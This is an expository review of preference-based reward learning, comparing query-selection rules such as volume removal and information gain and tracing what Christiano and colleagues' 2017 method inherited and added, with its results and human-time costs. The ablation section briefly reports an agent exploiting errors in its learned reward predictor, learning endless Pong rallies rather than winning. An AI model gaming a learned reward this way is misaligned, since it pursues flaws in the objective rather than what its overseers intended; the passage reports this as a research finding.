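For any weight vector, the probabilities of the two answers sum to 1. The average volumes removed by the two answers therefore also sum to 1, so the smaller can't exceed one half. If the trajectories are identical, each answer has a probability of one half under every weight vector, so each removes exactly half the volume, and no other query can do better.

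In the example, asking about an identical pair would reduce the beliefs in W and V from 0.5 each to 0.25 each. This removes half the volume, but rescaling the total to 1 restores the original beliefs. The objective gives this query the same value as the one about overtaking, which would have raised one belief to 0.9. Sadigh's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the volume removed, and a learner could remove volume at the fastest possible rate by asking useless questions.

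Yet the method had worked in simulations. Bıyık and colleagues think this was because the optimiser failed to find the global maximum. The objective has many local maxima, and the optimiser often stopped at one where the trajectories differed and the answer was informative.

There is a complication, because the proof depends on answer probabilities that sum to 1. To speed up the sampling of weights, Sadigh's dissertation replaces the logistic function with a simpler one:

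min(1, exp(s)),

where s is the score of the chosen trajectory minus the score of the other. An answer that agrees with a weight vector leaves the belief in it unchanged, and one that disagrees reduces it. The values for the two answers now sum to more than 1. When the trajectories are identical, s is zero and the function equals 1 for both answers, so neither removes any volume. In the example, the odds under W and V are 9 to 1, so the simpler function multiplies the belief that disagrees with the answer by 1/9. The overtaking query then removes 0.44 of the volume, and the identical pair removes none. With this function, identical trajectories are the worst possible query.

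The published descriptions don't make clear whether Sadigh and colleagues used the logistic function or the simpler one when searching for queries. The dissertation uses the same symbol for both. Its volume guarantee assumes the logistic function, but its algorithm listing updates the beliefs with the simpler one. Bıyık and Sadigh introduce the simpler function to speed up sampling, then state the query objective in terms of answer probabilities. The objection applies to volume removal with a logistic response model, but it may not apply to every program that Sadigh and colleagues ran.

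### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues' remedy was to choose the query with the largest information gain. This is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the learner knew the person's weights:

H(answer) − E[H(answer given the weights)].

H is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the person's answer, and the second is high when the person would find the choice difficult. The best questions are therefore ones the person can answer confidently but the learner can't predict.

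For the query about overtaking, the learner gives each answer a 50% chance, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either weight vector the probabilities are 90% and 10%, so the second term is 0.47 bits and the information gain, the difference between the two, is 0.53 bits. For identical trajectories both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero, the lowest possible value. The calculation uses the same samples as volume removal and takes about as long.

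Expected belief change had avoided the problem seven years earlier, because it also compares rescaled beliefs before and after an answer.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain and volume removal in four simulated environments, using 100 randomly chosen sets of true weights. Information gain learned faster in all four and led to fewer wrong answers from the simulated users, especially in the early queries. Allowing users to answer "about equal" helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer maximize its objective, but information gain still did better.

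They also tested the two rules on people, with 15 participants in driving and ball-tossing simulations and 12 using a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, and participants preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain. This is much stronger evidence about human judgement than Wilson and colleagues' tests, though information gain still relies on a response model to predict which questions people will find easy.

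In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), Biyik, Anari and Sadigh no longer used volume removal and used information gain instead. They kept the simpler function for sampling weights.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

Choosing questions by information gain means trying to reduce uncertainty about every weight. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that this can waste questions. Suppose one weight in a driving reward matters only on ice. A question about it may yield as much information as a question about following distance, but the answer will rarely change what the car does. And when different sets of weights lead to exactly the same behaviour, there is no practical reason to find out which is correct.

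Their rule chooses the query whose answer is expected to leave the still-plausible reward functions most similar to one another. The designer has to decide in advance which kind of similarity matters, such as whether two reward functions rank trajectories in the same way. Ellis and colleagues tested the rule on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and a language task. It outperformed information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

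All these methods need a way to represent uncertainty about the reward, which is harder when the reward is a neural network with thousands of weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways to represent this uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries per task and simulated answers. It tested each with three rules for selecting queries: information gain, entropy, and disagreement between sampled reward models, which is similar to the rule Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random selection for all five. A selection rule can therefore do worse than random selection if it is poorly suited to how the learner represents uncertainty.

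Better predictions of people's choices did not always lead to better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik's method predicted preferences at least as well as the other four, but policies trained on each method's rewards performed about equally well. With answers from crowdworkers instead of simulated ones, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attributed this to disagreement among the workers, which their method could not represent because it was designed to learn one person's preferences.

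## Which parts of the 2017 method were new

By June 2017, when Christiano and colleagues published their method, researchers had developed more than a dozen ways of learning from preferences. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) sorted them by design choices in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They submitted the survey in December 2016 and published it a year later, so they must have added Christiano and colleagues' method while revising. Christiano and colleagues instead cited a shorter, preliminary survey from 2013, in which Wirth and Fürnkranz mainly separated methods that give each policy a numerical value from methods that only compare policies.

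The 2017 survey makes finer distinctions, including whether the person compares two actions, two states or two trajectories. Judging actions or states is hard because the person has to foresee what will follow. Trajectories show the outcome, but the algorithm then has to work out which steps led to the preference.

Some methods learn a policy directly from the answers and some learn which action is better in each state, but most learn a score. The score can apply to a whole trajectory, as in APRIL, or to each step. A score for each step works like a reward, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise it.

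The trajectories can come from the current policy, if it is random enough to keep producing varied behaviour, or from a separate search for informative behaviour. The policy can improve through direct search over its parameters, reinforcement learning, or planning with a known model of the environment.

On these criteria, the earlier method most similar to the 2017 one was in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016). Its algorithm learned a reward for each step and needed no model of the environment. In each round, the agent made ten runs with its current policy, and a simulated expert compared the most promising run with the best one so far. The algorithm then refitted the reward and moved the policy towards actions with better expected results, but only by a limited amount per round. This limit kept the policy partly random, so later runs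 still varied.

On the acrobot task, Wirth and colleagues' method had a median return of −211 after 15 rounds, compared with −385 for an earlier method by two of the same researchers. They suggested that a learner may not need an elaborate search for informative behaviour if it controls its own randomness well.

| | APRIL (2012) | Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Wirth and colleagues (2016) | Christiano and colleagues (June 2017) | Sadigh and colleagues (July 2017) |
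|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert compares | A whole run with the best so far | Two short clips with the same start | A whole run with the best so far | Two clips of 1–2 seconds, usually with different starts | Two short trajectories with the same start |
| What the algorithm learns | A score for whole runs | A distribution over policies | A reward for each step | A reward for each step | Weights of a reward |
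| Source of trajectories | A search for the most useful demonstration | Policies sampled from the current belief | The current policy | The current policy | An optimiser that designs both |
| How the policy improves | Evolutionary search | Choice of the most probable policy | Reinforcement learning | Deep reinforcement learning | Planning with the learned reward |
| Features | Automatic clusters of sensor and motor readings | Hand-chosen functions of the state | Grid cells, or closeness to stored examples | None made by hand | Five hand-chosen driving measurements |
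| Who answered | Simulated expert | Simulated expert | Simulated expert | Contractors, the researchers and a simulated expert | Study participants and simulated users |
| Number of queries | About 15 | 50 in mountain car | 15–40 | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | 10 per participant |

The last row is not a ranking of efficiency, because the tasks differ enormously in difficulty.

### The training loop

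The 2017 system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. A program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. A second learning algorithm fits the reward predictor to the answers.

The predictor averages the outputs of three neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. To choose pairs for comparison, the program draws ten times as many as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions differ most. It requests comparisons most often at the start of training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an agent that had not yet learned anything.

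### What the method inherited

Learning a reward from comparisons and then training an agent to maximise it was an old idea by 2017. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as APRIL and its 2014 successor. It has even more in common with the 2016 method, which already assigned a reward to each step, sampled trajectories from the current policy and kept collecting preferences as the policy improved. For the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which, like the 2016 method, limits how far the policy can move in one update. Yet they mention the 2016 paper only in a list of related work.

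The 2017 method took its short clips from Wilson and colleagues and used the existing Bradley–Terry model to connect rewards to answers. Choosing questions by uncertainty was not new either. Wilson and colleagues had looked for disagreement between sampled policies, and a 2014 method by Daniel and colleagues had used uncertainty about a reward learned from numerical ratings.

### What it added

Wilson and colleagues started both clips in the same state, but Christiano and colleagues cut theirs from ordinary runs, so the two clips being compared usually begin in different states. Wirth and colleagues saw different starting states as a serious obstacle, because a person may prefer a clip for where it starts rather than for what the agent did. They wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons, even though their survey covers the 2017 method.

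A reward for each step reduces the problem. If people prefer clips in which the robot is upright, the predictor can give upright positions a high reward, however the robot got there. The instructions for the Atari games also told people to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got there.

The 2017 method also added a deep network that predicts the reward. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit Christiano and colleagues with the first use of a deep network for this purpose. APRIL had already used smaller neural networks, with 37 or 397 weights, to represent policies. Researchers had also computed scores with methods more complex than weighted sums, including decision trees and Gaussian processes, a statistical method that requires a lot of computation on large datasets.

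The robotics tasks did not strictly need a deep network. The predictor had only two layers of 64 units, and Christiano and colleagues note that a quadratic formula could have represented all of those rewards. The Atari games are a better test of whether a deep network was needed. There the predictor had four convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images. Its input was the last four screens at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and it was not given features such as the position of the ball.

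Christiano and colleagues contrast this with the "hand-coded features" of APRIL and the 2014 paper. The description is only partly right. APRIL's features came from automatic clustering, and its designers stressed that this required no knowledge of the task. "Hand-coded" is fairer for the 2014 paper, where the researchers supplied the features for balancing a pole. Abdelkareem and colleagues still call the features in Akrour and colleagues' early work hand-coded, although the same sentence attributes those features to a clustering algorithm.

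The 2017 method was new in learning features from images. APRIL had already produced features automatically by clustering, but its clustering suited agents with only a few sensor readings. On an Atari screen, a tiny change in the ball's position can decide the game while leaving almost every pixel the same, so grouping screens by overall similarity would miss it.

Asynchronous training was new too. APRIL and the 2016 method alternated between asking a question and improving the policy. In the 2017 system, the agent kept training while people answered, which is practical when a run takes tens of millions of steps and contractors work at irregular times. But this meant the reward changed while the agent was learning to maximise it, so Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward.

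Finally, the 2017 method was new in using non-experts to supervise deep reinforcement learning. The people who answered were mostly contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. People had trained agents before. In TAMER, a 2009 system, a trainer gives positive or negative feedback on the agent's recent actions and the algorithm learns a reward from it, but the tasks were simple enough for the agent to learn quickly. Some other systems learned only while a person was giving feedback, which is impractical for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours of play to master. Wirth and colleagues describe a robot arm that learned from people's preferences how to hand over a bottle.

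The contractors were "non-expert" only in a qualified sense, because they received a short description of what to prefer in each task. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were told to prefer movement to the right and to use height as the tiebreaker. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes before judging. The benchmark tests therefore show that an agent can learn a goal from people who apply a stated criterion, which is easier than learning preferences that nobody has put into words.

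### Results on robots and Atari games

The benchmark tasks had known rewards, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They also removed indirect clues by blacking out the score on the Atari screen and letting an episode continue after the robot fell over, because the agent could learn from an early ending that something had gone wrong.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robotics tasks. On most tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and equally efficient compared with those of a simulated expert that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers were clearly better on the four-legged Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright,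 but it guided learning less well.

These comparisons rest on limited evidence. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the results with simulated feedback are averages of five. A researcher, rather than a contractor, answered the questions for two of the eight tasks.

The seven Atari games were harder, and people answered 5,500 queries for each. On most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. The agent learned a substantial amount on most games but matched ordinary reinforcement learning on only some.

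In two of the disappointing games, Qbert and Breakout, the method seems to have fallen short for different reasons. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. An agent trained on simulated answers eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the human judgements were probably the problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing. In Breakout, human error cannot be the whole explanation, because even an agent trained on perfectly consistent simulated answers never matched one trained on the true reward. It reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

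In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward from the game. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright after 900 queries, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 queries, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300. These examples are the closest to the method's real purpose, but the researchers gave all the feedback themselves, so the results show what informed users can achieve in an hour and are little evidence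 of what non-experts could do. Because there was no true reward to measure, the only evidence of success is videos.

### Removing parts of the method

To find out which parts mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the agents with simulated answers. Collecting all the answers at the start of training made the results much worse. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that the early clips did not show, where the predictor's reward estimates can be wrong, and the agent can exploit those errors. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, which produced endless rallies.

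Clips were much more useful than single frames in the robotics tasks, where single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to give the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand a very short clip, while the time they took to judge longer clips grew roughly in line with length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in this way.

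The rule for choosing questions was the weakest part. In some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random, and Christiano et al. call it "a crude approximation". They would have preferred a rule based on how much an answer is expected to improve the agent's behaviour, and cite APRIL as an example. People may also find it hard to judge the pairs on which the three networks disagree, but these tests could not show this because the simulated expert never made mistakes.

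In another test, the predictor learned to reproduce the true total reward of each clip instead of learning from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, even though the totals contain more information, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari, where the training procedure in effect used only the sign of each reward, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

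### How much human time it took

Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In the Atari experiments, each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run. Watching the whole run at the speed of the clips would take more than 900 hours.

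The contractors needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task, at an average of 3 to 5 seconds per query. At that pace, 700 queries take 35 to 58 minutes, and 5,500 take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. To finish the Atari queries in 5 hours, contractors would therefore have had to answer near the fast end of the range.

The human time required was small for such difficult tasks, but no less than earlier methods had needed. Christiano and colleagues report that their experiments took more human time than Akrour and colleagues' did, but less than ten times as much, for about a hundred times as many comparisons. The hundredfold figure is roughly right, since 700 comparisons is 47 times APRIL's 15, and 5,500 is 367 times. Each comparison took less time because the clips were short. For both ratios to hold, each earlier comparison must have taken more than ten times as long, or at least 30 to 50 seconds, which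 is plausible when the expert has to watch a whole run.

The time ratio is only a rough estimate, because most of Akrour and colleagues' experiments used answers from simulated experts and had no human time to measure. The earlier learners also started with more help, which is partly why two demonstrations were enough in the 2014 pole-balancing test. Christiano and colleagues included a similar task and collected 700 human answers for it, as for every robotics task.

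Wirth and colleagues give 5 to 40 preferences as typical for the simple problems in earlier work, and list the large number of preferences the 2017 method needs among its main weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues argued that reducing the number further would bring diminishing returns, because the cost of labels was already close to the cost of computing. They estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 if the contractors earned the US minimum wage.
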